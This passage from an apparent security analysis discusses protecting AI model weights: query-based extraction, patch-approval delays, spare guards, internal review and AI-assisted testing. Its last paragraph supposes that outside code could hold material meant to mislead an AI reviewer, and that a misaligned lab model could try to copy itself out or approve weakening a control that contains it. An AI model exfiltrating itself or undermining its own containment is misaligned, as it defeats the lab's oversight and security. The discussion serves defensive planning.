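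Attackers can also use a permitted interface. The Google DeepMind paper cites work by Carlini and others in which an attacker gradually recovered approximate weights, or details of a model's design, just by sending queries. Others have trained imitations on a model's answers. A guard could correctly pass each of these messages, so the lab would have to look for suspicious patterns across many requests and probably limit how many each user can send.

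A fixed interface also constrains researchers. A team that wants to return a new kind of data must either wait for approval or fit the data into an existing field. Reusing a field would be tempting, but it would defeat the purpose of inspecting that field.

#### Keeping approved spares

Loughry describes a real installation with two cross-domain solutions, one of them a spare that could take over if the other failed. A lab could install an approved patch on the spare, check that it works and then switch over with almost no interruption. But this would shorten only D, so in the slow example the average wait would fall from 16 months to 15 at best.

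Identical spares also share the same flaws, so a spare from a different supplier would be much more useful. The lab could switch to it within hours of learning about a serious flaw in the first. For the encrypted links between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues go further and place two encryptors from different suppliers in series, so that an attacker has to defeat both. The same arrangement should work for rate limiters, which are simple enough to chain. Two different guards in series would be more awkward, since a message would have to satisfy both sets of rules.

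There is no public record of how often such a pair has protected a site while a patch waited for approval. The lab would have to buy, maintain and get approval for two products, and its staff may make more configuration mistakes with two systems they know moderately well than with one they know thoroughly. If the second device is kept in reserve instead of running in series with the first, it also needs patches while idle, because switching to it to avoid a new flaw may otherwise expose the lab to older, unpatched ones.

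#### Using the lab's own independent team

A lab that reviews its own devices can start reviewing a patch the day it is released. If the lab bundled fixes weekly, reviewed each bundle in a week and installed it in a day, the average wait would be about eleven and a half days. It could install urgent fixes sooner. These figures are illustrative, but no other remedy removes as much of the delay.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues already relies on internal review of the code that enters a weight enclave, and it bars anyone from writing and running code interactively inside one. It also requires at least two authorized people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and a lab could sensibly apply the same rule to any change in the outbound limit. However, this is a plan, and no lab has published results from it. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that labs must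 now treat their sites like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls, without a proven basis for judging them.

The review loses some independence, because the reviewers and the people waiting for the patch have the same employer. The lab also loses the NSA's knowledge of how foreign states attack these devices, which a private team can't easily replace. The reviewers should at least report to someone who isn't responsible for model releases, and outside testers could repeat a sample of their work each year.

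Loughry quotes a definition of reciprocity from a 2011 government conference, under which one agency examines another's documented tests and runs only the additional ones it wants. A lab might recover part of the loss by keeping equally good records and offering them to a government that later wanted to use its models. Officials have been slow to accept one another's tests, though, and might be even slower to accept a company's.

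Internal review works best with a small device. A few good engineers could read every line of a rate limiter's code each time it changed, but they couldn't do that for a cluster.

#### Testing with AI

AI could shorten T by reading the changes, writing tests and attacking the patched device. Models can find flaws quickly, but people still have to confirm which ones are real. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) notes that Anthropic had professional security contractors validate every bug report from its work with the Mythos model. If a model produces 100 reports overnight and the contractors can check ten a day, the review still takes two working weeks.

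AI also finds more flaws that need fixing. Suppose it cuts the review time in the slow example from ten months to five but raises the number of fixes from two a month to four. The average wait falls to eight and a half months, but 34 fixes are now waiting instead of 32. The device is still safer than before if attackers would have found the same flaws anyway.

Attackers can also target the reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues warn that outside code may contain material designed to mislead an AI system that reviews it. They also count the lab's own models among the possible thieves, since a misaligned model might try to copy itself out. If such a model were asked to approve a patch for the lab's rate limiter, it would be checking a control meant to contain it. The lab could use a different model to look for flaws, but a person should read the change and sign it.
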